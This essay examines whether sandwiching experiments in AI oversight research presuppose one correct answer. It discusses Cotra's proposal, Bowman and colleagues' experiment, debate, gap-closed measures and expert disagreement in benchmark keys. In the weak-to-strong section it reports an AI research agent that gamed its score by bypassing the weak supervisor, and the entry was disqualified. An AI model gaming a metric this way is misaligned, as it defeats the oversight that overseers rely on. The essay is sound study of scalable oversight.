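# Do sandwiching experiments presuppose a single correct answer?

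## What is a sandwiching experiment, and what does it compare?

A sandwiching experiment tests a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Non-experts in a subject supervise an AI that is better at it than they are. Researchers then measure the result against experts who are better at the subject than the AI. The name refers to the AI's ability falling between that of the two groups. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and a team based mostly at the AI company Anthropic ran a first version in 2022.

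Sandwiching experiments are part of research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Developers train language models (programs that produce text, such as the GPT series) partly on human ratings. People score or compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot distinguish true answers from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

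Researchers have proposed several ways of helping the raters, such as having one AI criticise another's answer. These methods are hard to test, because if an AI knows more than everybody, nobody can check whether the supervision worked, and if it knows less than its supervisors, they hardly need the method. In a sandwiching experiment, people who know less than the AI supervise it, and people who know more check the result. Whether such a check makes sense only for questions with one correct answer depends on what the researchers compare, and the original proposal and the first experiment make different comparisons.

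### Cotra's proposal

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. GPT-3 had trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued whatever text it received as a random internet user would. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some sizeable group of people at a task. She wanted researchers to find out how people in that group could get the model to do its best work, and how they could tell whether it had.

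Cotra was interested in tasks she called *fuzzy*, such as giving advice, summarising a text or writing a story, where no simple algorithm or rule can determine whether the work is good. Health advice has no signal comparable to the one in Go, where a program can record each game as won or lost, which was enough to train AlphaGo Zero to surpass every human player. She thought a task was probably not fuzzy enough to be worth the effort if people could write down an algorithm for what they wanted or if a dataset already demonstrated it.

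Cotra considered the closest earlier work to be a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than those the posters had written. But the workers who gave the feedback could still judge a summary by reading it, and Cotra wanted to go a step further. She proposed placing a model between a less capable and a more capable group of people, then working out how to help the first group "reproduce the judgments" of the second.

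In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a coding model through demonstrations and feedback. The researchers then look for a process that lets people who cannot code train an equally good model. In another, the model translates between English and French, and the weaker supervisors are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other. In a third, people who know very little economics or physics supervise long written answers on those subjects. She expected the weaker group to need a lot of help: models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, ways to split a problem among many people, and ways to separate the workers' good judgements from their mistakes.

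A sandwiching experiment compares a model that experts supervised with one that non-experts supervised, using the experts' judgement as the standard. This does not require a list of correct answers. An economist can judge an essay on an economic question without believing that only one essay would be acceptable. However, Cotra's wording does not always distinguish expert judgement from truth. In an appendix on what to do once AI surpasses every expert, she wrote of a reference model trained on a "ground truth signal".

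The whole design depends on a condition in the same appendix, that the researchers keep the experts' knowledge out of the tools that help the non-experts. Cotra reasoned that if similar tools work in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect them to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Success with tools that contained the experts' knowledge would not support this conclusion, because once a model is better than the best humans, there are no experts to supply that knowledge.

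### Roles, loops and two simplifications

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles:

- The *non-expert participants* understand the task and want to get it right, but they lack some knowledge or skill without which they can neither do it reliably nor supervise a model that does it.
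- The *model* has most or all of that knowledge but does not reliably apply it when someone simply asks. The authors call a model "capable" of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it some good examples, gets it to perform well, and "misaligned" if it is capable in this sense and still performs poorly when asked without that help.
- The *expert evaluators* have everything the non-experts are missing, and they too act in good faith. The authors treat their evaluation as the upper limit on how good supervision of the model can be.

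In this description, the two groups differ in what they know, and the protocol does not account for differences in what they want.

The experiment then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts make as many attempts as they like to get the model to do the task properly, and stop when they are convinced that it does. The experts review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision technique and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do. The eventual aim is a technique that people can get right on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

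The non-expert participants cannot use live advice from experts or existing expert written material, and the experts take part only at the end of each cycle. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this restriction with Cotra's medical case, asking whether people with no clinical training could, without consulting clinicians or medical literature, get a language model to give only appropriate advice.

The *overseer* is whoever judges or steers the stronger AI's work, usually a person and sometimes a weaker AI. The *oversight method* is the procedure the overseer follows, such as chatting with the model. Researchers score the overseer's answer against a *reference answer*, whatever its source. An *answer key* is a fixed list of reference answers, one per question. The *ground truth* is the correct answer itself, which the reference answer stands in for but can get wrong.

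To get a first experiment running, Bowman and colleagues simplified the protocol. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it or look inside it. They also replaced the experts with multiple-choice tests that came with answer keys, and counted how many answers matched the key.

Keeping the model fixed loses fairly little. If people can reliably get good answers from a model by talking to it, that is already useful, and the answers could later be used to retrain it. The answer key changes the experiment more. The experiment now compares the letter the overseer chose with the letter in the key, whereas Cotra had compared one trained model with another. The paper acknowledged one drawback, that without experts it was not easy to measure the best performance an expert could have got from the same model, but still regarded progress in the simplified setting as progress on the general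 problem. The key also moved the work somewhat away from fuzzy tasks, since somebody had already written down the answer to every question.

### The first experiment

The questions came from two datasets. MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues' *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a large set of multiple-choice questions from a wide range of fields, many at the level of professional exams. QuALITY tests reading comprehension. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to set questions on texts of around 5,000 words, each with four possible answers. Other readers then answered the questions, and their majority vote determined the reference answer. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority settled on one answer and a majority also rated the question answerable and unambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620. On about 4% of the original questions,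 the vote went against the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. The voters may have read the text better or worse than the writer did, so the reference answer to those questions may differ from the ground truth.

Bowman and colleagues recruited five participants for each dataset. Each participant answered 100 questions with help from an AI assistant (a 52-billion-parameter language model), then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the assistant had the full text.

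The authors then excluded one participant from each group. Unaided, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above their fellow participants and above the model's best result alone. The exclusion follows from the design, which requires participants who perform worse than the model. The authors conceded that it also makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. The scores below come from the remaining four people in each group.

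| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | Timed QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the assistant, a participant gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and beat the best model-only result by about 10 points on each. The participant still scored below the experts, by about 15 points on MMLU and 17 on QuALITY.

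No experts took part, however, and the two figures in the bottom row were obtained differently. The 90% for MMLU is an assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find them (about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, for instance) and "an educated guess" where they could not. The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured by taking the majority vote of three new readers on 367 questions, but those readers were ordinary crowdworkers. They counted as experts only because they had time to finish the story, so the gap between overseer and expert on QuALITY comes from reading time, whereas on MMLU it comes from specialist knowledge.

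One participant working on MMLU wrote in their notes that the assistant seemed to "excel when there is only one answer". Those working on QuALITY found it more useful for facts than for interpretation. When asked about a story's message, it tended to invent things or rely on faint hints in the text. The experiment could not test this further because the datasets leave little room for questions with more than one good answer. The authors list their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limitations of their results.

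Another limit they listed is that participants saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which tactics worked. Real overseers of a superhuman AI would not get this feedback. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the weighted vote of the assisted participants reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

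A later reanalysis raises doubt about what the MMLU gain measured. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. The researchers suggested that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This would raise the team's score above that of either member without anyone judging the model's reasoning, and it would stop helping once the model could answer every question the person could. Longer conversations may also just reflect harder questions, so the pattern is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

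Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. They chose questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would seldom know the answer. The model answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly. The assisted participants answered 71% correctly, so they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the model. Both experiments used an answer key, which can show whether an overseer reached the right answer but not whether they oversaw the model at all.

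### Debate, consultancy and later designs

Chatting with a model is the simplest oversight method, and Bowman and colleagues meant it as a baseline. Much of the later work tests *debate*, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and the overseer, or judge, decides between them. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it before deciding. In a milder form, *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

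Michael and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on QuALITY stories that the judges could not read, and described the set-up as a variant of sandwiching. People who had read the story, many of them from a university debate team, played the AIs. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were about equally accurate with both methods.

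Later experiments have mostly kept the comparison with a known answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave judges one true and one false statement about an unfamiliar technology. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker AI models as judges on code and logic puzzles that a program can check. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a different standard in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They scored a non-expert's plan for a website by the share of that user's own requirements it met.

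## Where does the assumption of one correct answer enter the design?

Somebody who objects that sandwiching presupposes a single correct answer could mean several different things, and the design depends on only some of them. At least six claims are involved:

- *Existence*: the question has a correct answer, whether or not anybody knows it.
- *Uniqueness*: the question has no more than one correct answer. Two wordings of the same answer count as one.
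- *Independence*: the answer is correct whatever experts think, so all of them could be wrong about it.
- *Authority*: experts are closer to the correct answer than non-experts are.
- *Checkability*: researchers can establish the correct answer at the time of the experiment.
- *Common ordering*: people can rank answers as better or worse on a scale they share, even if no answer counts as the correct one.

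A question can satisfy some of these and fail others. Whether a particular patient will be alive in five years has one correct answer, but nobody can check it today. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode as an example of unreliable human judgement in research. The episode also shows that independence can hold where authority fails, because the aether's existence did not depend on what physicists believed, and their expertise did not bring them closer to the truth on this question.

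If a question has no correct answer, experts can be authorities only in the looser sense that they are better than non-experts at telling which of two answers is better. This assumes a shared ranking of answers that experts can be right about.

### What each part of the experiment needs

The first step, choosing a task, doesn't require a correct answer. It requires a common ordering, because experts, the model and non-experts must all be ranked on one scale. It also requires treating the experts as the authority, because they must rank highest.

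The experiment takes the experts' authority for granted, though. If they judge everyone's work by their own standard, it would be strange if they came last. Evidence that they deserve this authority has to come from outside, such as from patients who recover or bridges that stay up. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggests using evidence of this kind for AI that surpasses every expert. People usually find it easier to recognise a good outcome, especially after some time has passed, than to work out how to achieve it. Researchers could therefore compare a stock-picking model supervised by analysts with one trained on how prices actually moved over a year, instead of treating the analysts' judgment as the standard.

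The next step is to set the reference answer. If live experts judge the work, the design again needs only authority and a common ordering. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for a non-expert, and they write that expert evaluation "provides a ground truth" for such tasks. This is a strong form of authority because it treats the experts' verdict as the truth. It therefore depends on choosing tasks that experts judge correctly, which would exclude a question like the existence of the aether, about which physicists were wrong.

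An answer key also requires each question to have a checkable answer, and normally only one. A key can also conceal that the experts never gave an answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, but the dataset's compiler classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous without recording which ones they were. An overseer who answered "unknown" for one of those mushrooms would be marked wrong despite agreeing with the field guide.

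Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. By "ground truth" they mean the set of labels, or reference answers, and in that sense they are right. In another of their examples, a program that sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pixels with five broader types, a new program reached 92%. Their choice of how finely to divide the terrain changed the score. But the correct answer can be independent of experts even when the reference answer results from a long series of human decisions. For example, whether a mushroom is poisonous does not depend on what experts write in a field guide.

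Scoring multiple-choice answers by accuracy requires only that exactly one of the listed options be correct. A question about a story's message can offer one defensible option and three plainly wrong ones, and the scoring works even if critics could think of other good answers. However, an experiment that uses such questions doesn't test whether the overseer can choose between two good answers. When answers are open-ended, scoring them against a single reference answer will count other good answers as mistakes.

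The researchers then want to infer from a good result that the method works, and would go on working for an AI that is better than any expert. This inference requires correctness to be independent of what the experts think, whether the experiment uses live experts or an answer key. If "correct" only meant "what the experts think", no AI could be better than the experts. Cotra remarked that AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. Such moves can still be good because the rules of Go determine who wins. For fuzzy tasks, the ranking of answers from better to worse has to be independent of the experts. A summary could be better than experts realise because it leaves out something false that they would have let through. It is less clear what would make a story better than any reader could recognise, and for tasks like that the inference may not hold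 beyond the level of the best human judges.

Debate experiments often assign one AI the true side. This requires that a correct answer exist and be checkable, and it adds the requirement that the opposing side be false. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote a false counterpart of similar length and detail for each. One pair concerns how many quantum computers will be in operation by 2030, which nobody knows yet, so they made it checkable by asking what the consulting firm McKinsey had estimated. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers likewise screened claims about COVID-19 for whether reliable sources could verify them, among other criteria, and ended up with 121.

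Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions because a debate on one might change what the judges believe without showing that their judgement had improved. In their experiment, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Without one side of the debate being true, the researchers could not have distinguished this improvement from persuasion.

A debate can go ahead without a single correct answer, since two AIs can argue for two defensible answers and a judge can still prefer one. But the researchers then can't score the judge's choice as right or wrong, and they no longer have an AI that they know is misleading somebody. Bowman and colleagues considered having such an AI an attraction of debate for sandwiching, because even a normally helpful model will look for the most compelling evidence for a wrong answer if it has to argue for one. When both answers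 are defensible, neither AI has to mislead anybody, so the experiment is less like supervising an untrustworthy system.

The assumption can also enter through the oversight method. Many methods break a hard question into easier parts for a person to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume a single human can judge each part clearly and correctly, whereas experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some parts. Replacing the answer key with live experts would not remove that assumption.

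### The share of the gap closed

A natural way to sum up a sandwiching experiment is to ask how much of the distance between non-experts and experts the oversight method covered:

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

A method scores 0 if non-experts do no better with it than without it, and 1 if it helps them do as well as experts. For an individual participant on MMLU in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the score is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8, or about 55%.

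The share of the gap that participants closed depends heavily on the expert score, which in this case is assumed. If experts would score 87%, participants closed 61% of the gap, and if experts would score 95%, they closed 48%. The share also depends on whether the scores are for individuals or groups. On MMLU, it falls to 50% for the weighted vote of four people, which scored 66.0% without the model and 78.0% with it. On timed QuALITY, it rises from 63% for individuals to 83% for the vote, which scored 50.0% without the model and 86.0% with it. The vote is probably the fairer comparison for QuALITY, since the expert score was itself based on a majority vote.

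Such mixtures are common in published human scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traces the origin of the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. For one task, researchers averaged individuals' scores and got 80%. For another, they combined five people's answers by majority vote and got 93.6%. A gap share that used both kinds of figure would partly measure the effect of voting.

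The fraction also becomes unstable when the gap is small. One of the participants Bowman and colleagues excluded scored 84% on MMLU without help, six points below the assumed expert level, so each additional correct answer out of 100 would have closed another 17% of the gap. If the person scores above the expert without help, the fraction no longer makes sense.

Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* uses a similar measure, with a weak AI model standing in for the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They then trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see the best it could do. Their *performance gap recovered* is the large model's improvement over the small model when trained on the imperfect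 labels, divided by its improvement over the small model when trained on correct labels. The top of this scale is the same large model under better supervision, so the measure is closer to Cotra's proposal than to an experiment with an answer key. It has the same weakness at the top as the gap share. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid when the weak model beats the supposed ceiling.

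Burns and colleagues used the same measure for very different kinds of correct answer. With plain training on the weak labels, their largest models often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tests, but usually only about 10% on data for training ChatGPT. In that data, people had compared several responses to a query, and the "correct" label was whichever response they preferred. The label therefore depends on people's preferences by construction, but the measure can still be calculated.

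Wen, Qiu and colleagues later used the measure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to grade AI agents that do research. On a dataset of chat preferences, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, and nine AI agents reached 0.97 in another five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as having a "single, objective measure of success". The score is objective in that a program can compute it, but the labels it relies on are still about which response is preferable. A high score also doesn't guarantee that any supervision took place. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified the entry.

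The share of the gap closed is easy to misread when the expert score doesn't measure closeness to the truth. Suppose experts write a key for 100 questions and get 10 of them wrong. They score 100 against their own key, and unassisted non-experts score 60. An overseer who answers every question correctly will match the key on only 90 and close 75% of the gap, while an overseer who gives the experts' answer to every question, including the 10 wrong ones, will close all of it. The share measures how far the overseer has moved from non-expert opinion towards expert opinion. Whether that is also movement towards the truth depends on the experts' authority, which has to be established in some other way.

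A shared ranking is also not enough to calculate the fraction of the gap that assistance closes. Judges may agree that the expert's essay is better than the assisted one, and the assisted one better than the unassisted one, without knowing whether the assisted essay closes 20% or 80% of the gap. For that they need ratings on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality, and exam scores provide this much more readily than opinions about essays do.

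### "Better" without one correct answer

The case for saying that sandwiching presupposes a single correct answer can be set out in four steps:

1. A sandwiching experiment tests whether an oversight method makes the supervision of non-experts better.
2. To call one result better than another, researchers need a standard that applies to both.
3. The only such standard is closeness to the one correct answer.
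4. So a sandwiching experiment makes sense only where each question has one correct answer.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The need for a standard is hard to dispute, and a sandwiching experiment also needs some idea of improvement, because Cotra wanted methods that get the best work out of a model. Cotra also wanted non-experts to reproduce the experts' judgements, but researchers can measure agreement without believing that either side is right. For example, they could test whether people who know nothing about astrology can get a model to write the horoscope that a trained astrologer would write. That might teach them something about how to extract specialised knowledge from a model, but hardly anyone would say that the overseers had become better at predicting people's lives. The argument therefore depends on the premise that better means closer to the one correct answer,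 which five cases test.

| Case | Existence | Uniqueness | Independence | Authority | Checkability | Common ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry exam question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Prognosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Later | Yes |
| Message of a story | Disputed | Doubtful | Disputed | In part | In part | In part |
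| Permissibility of abortion | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |

A chemistry exam question fits the assumption of one correct answer. Zinc in hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen, so an overseer who accepts "oxygen" from the model has supervised it badly. On questions like this, a better overseer is one who is right more often.

Translation, one of Cotra's own examples, is enough to refute the premise that a sandwiching experiment needs a single correct answer. The French phrase *il pleut des cordes* can become "it's pouring" or "it's raining cats and dogs", and both are better than the literal "it's raining ropes". People fluent in both languages can see this, but someone with only a dictionary may not. A sandwiching experiment is possible here because the experts know more than the non-experts and can rank the answers, even though there is no single correct translation.

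A defender of the argument could reply that even if there are many good translations, "is this translation better than that one?" has one correct answer, and that this may be the question the experiment is really about. A common ordering does imply that at least some comparisons have correct answers, and if none did, there would be nothing for the experiment to find out. But this assumption is much weaker than the one in the objection. It allows any number of answers to tie for first place, and it allows for pairs that nobody can rank, such as a literal translation and a freer one that suit different readers. Researchers already collect judgements of this type. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains ratings of critiques on dimensions such as centrality, which is roughly how much of an argument depends on the point under attack.

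A prognosis has one correct answer, but nobody knows it until later. Doctors can judge today whether a non-expert has obtained a sensible forecast from a model, and in five years the researchers can look up which patients survived. The experiment can therefore use the doctors' judgment as its standard at first and later check that judgment against the outcomes. However, closeness to the outcome is a fair standard only over many patients. A doctor who gives a patient a 90% chance of survival may have made the best forecast that the evidence allowed, even if the patient dies. A layperson who guessed death would be closer to the outcome without having judged better.

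Answers about the message of a story can be only partly ranked. Two readers may each find support in the text for a different message, and people disagree about whether the author, the text or the readers determine which is right. Still, a reading that depends on an event that never happens in the story is worse than one that doesn't. Someone who knows the story well can catch that mistake, while a participant who hasn't had time to read it may accept it from the model. An experiment could test whether an oversight method helps people reject readings based on invented events, but it would be much less useful for testing whether the method helps them choose between two good readings.

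The permissibility of abortion came up in the discussion of Cotra's post. Suppose the question has exactly one correct answer, which doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, as some philosophers believe about moral questions in general. The experiment would still lack an agreed standard, because people on opposite sides disagree about whose judgement to use. A philosopher or an obstetrician knows things about the subject that others don't, but it isn't obvious that this knowledge brings either of them closer to the correct answer, and a person who starts from different values has no reason to accept their ranking of the answers. So a single correct answer isn't sufficient for a workable experiment, and translation shows that it isn't necessary.

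At every stage, Cotra's proposal needs a common ordering of answers by quality and experts who are better than non-experts at applying it. To support conclusions about AI that surpasses the experts, the ordering must also be independent of what the experts think. The experts must be able to judge the work when they see it, but nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. Using an answer key adds the assumptions that exactly one of the options offered is correct and that somebody has checked the answers in advance. Assigning a debater the true side requires much the same assumptions. The objection therefore holds for most of the experiments run so far, but not for Cotra's design. That design is more vulnerable to doubts about the experts, because it assumes their authority and has no way to test it.

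## What happens to the score when experts disagree?

Cotra's design relies on experts to judge the work, and most later experiments rely on a written answer key. Researchers who checked question sets used to test AI models found that experts disagreed with the key, or with each other, on anywhere from about 6% to about a third of the items. An overseer scored against such a reference can lose points without doing anything wrong. The size and meaning of that loss depend on why the experts disagree.

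### What the audits found

MMLU was one of the two datasets in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions are faulty. For that study, 14 experts re-examined 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, checking the original source where they could find it. Some subjects were much worse than others. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key. The key to one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two are equivalent.

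A perfect overseer who lost a point on every faulty question would score about 93.5% on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues' assisted participants scored 75.4%, so if their questions were faulty at the average rate, the faults would explain only a small part of the shortfall. Faulty questions matter more for comparisons within a subject. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology with 57%, but came joint first with 93% once Gema and colleagues left out the faulty questions.

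*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much harder test, contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers then had other experts audit 300 questions, removed or revised questions with problems like those the audit found, and had another 300 audited. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The reviews were the same in both cases, so the difference of about seven points came from the counting rule.

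A team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified*, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and labelling 689 uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 questions had a wrong key. We can estimate what share of questions had their wording or answer changed from the model results. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 points on those questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the test. The same calculation for the other six models in the results table gives 24% to 29%.

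For *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a set of graduate-level science questions, experts answered questions written by others in their field. They gave the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Researchers often use a smaller version of GPQA, selected largely for expert agreement. This selection removes many bad questions, but it also makes those experts' score on the smaller set an unfair measure of expert ability.

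Grading by computer doesn't remove the problem either. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, auditors estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken.

HealthBench is closer to what Cotra had in mind, because physicians judge health advice directly. In each case, they decide whether a model's reply to a health question meets a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, nearly all of them judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random, matching the overall pass rate, would disagree on about 35%.

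### Mistakes, unclear questions and standpoints

Experts may disagree because one has made a mistake, such as misreading the question or misremembering a fact. They may also disagree because the question is unclear, so each is answering a slightly different one. MMLU's professional law questions, for instance, don't specify that US law applies. Finally, experts who understand the question the same way and know the same facts may still differ in standpoint. For example, two physicians might disagree about how much risk a patient should accept before going to hospital.

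Researchers can correct a mistaken answer key or rewrite an unclear question, but neither fix would resolve disagreement between experts who have different standpoints. It is therefore important to know how much disagreement each cause produces.

Some HealthBench conversations have labels for the type of uncertainty in them, which physicians agreed on in a separate process. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% where only medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations without uncertainty. Perhaps physicians find it fairly easy to agree that a reply should admit what medicine doesn't know. Unclear questions seem to be a real cause of disagreement, but the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

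The physicians also differed little in overall strictness. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. This counts against a simple divide between strict and lenient physicians, but it doesn't rule out standpoints that matter only in particular cases, which would fall under "everything else" along with plain mistakes.

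Experts sometimes disagree because of the answer options they are given. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which experts sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they advertise, such as lower costs or greater safety. The task allowed only one category per sentence. When annotators answered a yes-or-no question about each benefit, nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. If a sentence promises both savings and safety, two experts who must choose one category can disagree without either misreading it. Letting them choose both would remove that disagreement.

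A single dataset can also contain both settled and contested questions. In *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025), people answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political, 0.48 for whether it was intolerant and 0.38 for whether it encouraged reflection. The researchers used the majority answer as the reference only for questions with an alpha of at least 0.667. This is a sensible precaution, but a low alpha doesn't show why people disagree, since a badly worded question can fall below the threshold as easily as a question of values.

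### Separating a standpoint from an error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, proposed a statistical model that keeps these causes apart. Its simpler version gives each item j one true label, μ_j, which annotators may miss. The extended version lets annotator i have a truth of their own:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the group's shared interpretation of item j, and δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets it. The model adds three kinds of error to the annotator's personal truth: β_j for the difficulty of the item, ρ_i for the annotator's general tendencies, and σ_ijt for lapses on occasion t.

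Suppose two physicians judge whether a reply to the parent of a feverish child was cautious enough. One thinks such a reply should always mention emergency care, and the other thinks this would frighten parents needlessly. That difference belongs in δ. If the parent never gave the child's age, both physicians will find the case hard, and that difficulty belongs in β. One of them may be careless with every case, which belongs in ρ, or may have skimmed this reply at the end of a long shift, which belongs in σ.

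In the extended model, μ_j is what the group of experts has in common, not a ground truth that holds whatever they think. For a panel of nineteenth-century physicists asked about the aether, μ_j would be that the aether exists.

To tell δ from error, researchers need several experts to judge the same items, and each expert to judge them again after enough time to forget the first answer. If experts agree with their own earlier answers 95% of the time but with each other only 70%, most of their disagreement is stable. If they agree with themselves only 72% of the time, most of it is probably due to lapses. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody can make this comparison there. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

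Chew and colleagues tried their model on a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 sentence pairs, whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between sentence pairs than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only answers later rejected by the annotator who gave them, the variation was almost entirely between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for sentence pairs). Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more readily than others did.

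The researchers concluded that individual truths described the task better than a single shared truth. The evidence is suggestive at best. The study had only four annotators, and in the analysis of who accepted whose answers, the reviewer's strictness (1.08) and the item's difficulty (0.97) both mattered more than the pairing (0.48). A strict reviewer doesn't necessarily have a different truth. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that pairs could also agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

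A misconception can be as stable as a standpoint, because someone who learned the wrong rule will apply it again in two months. Repeated answers separate stable disagreement from lapses, but researchers can't tell from them whether a stable disagreement is a mistake. To find that out, they have to show the experts each other's evidence and see who changes their mind. Phan and colleagues describe audits in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, unknown to the others, that was essential to confirming the answer. If the others accept the answer once they see such a paper, they disagreed because they didn't know about the evidence.

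### One truth and a faulty key

Consider yes-or-no questions that each have one correct answer, and a key that is right 90% of the time. An overseer who is right with probability q matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the overseer's expected score is:

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

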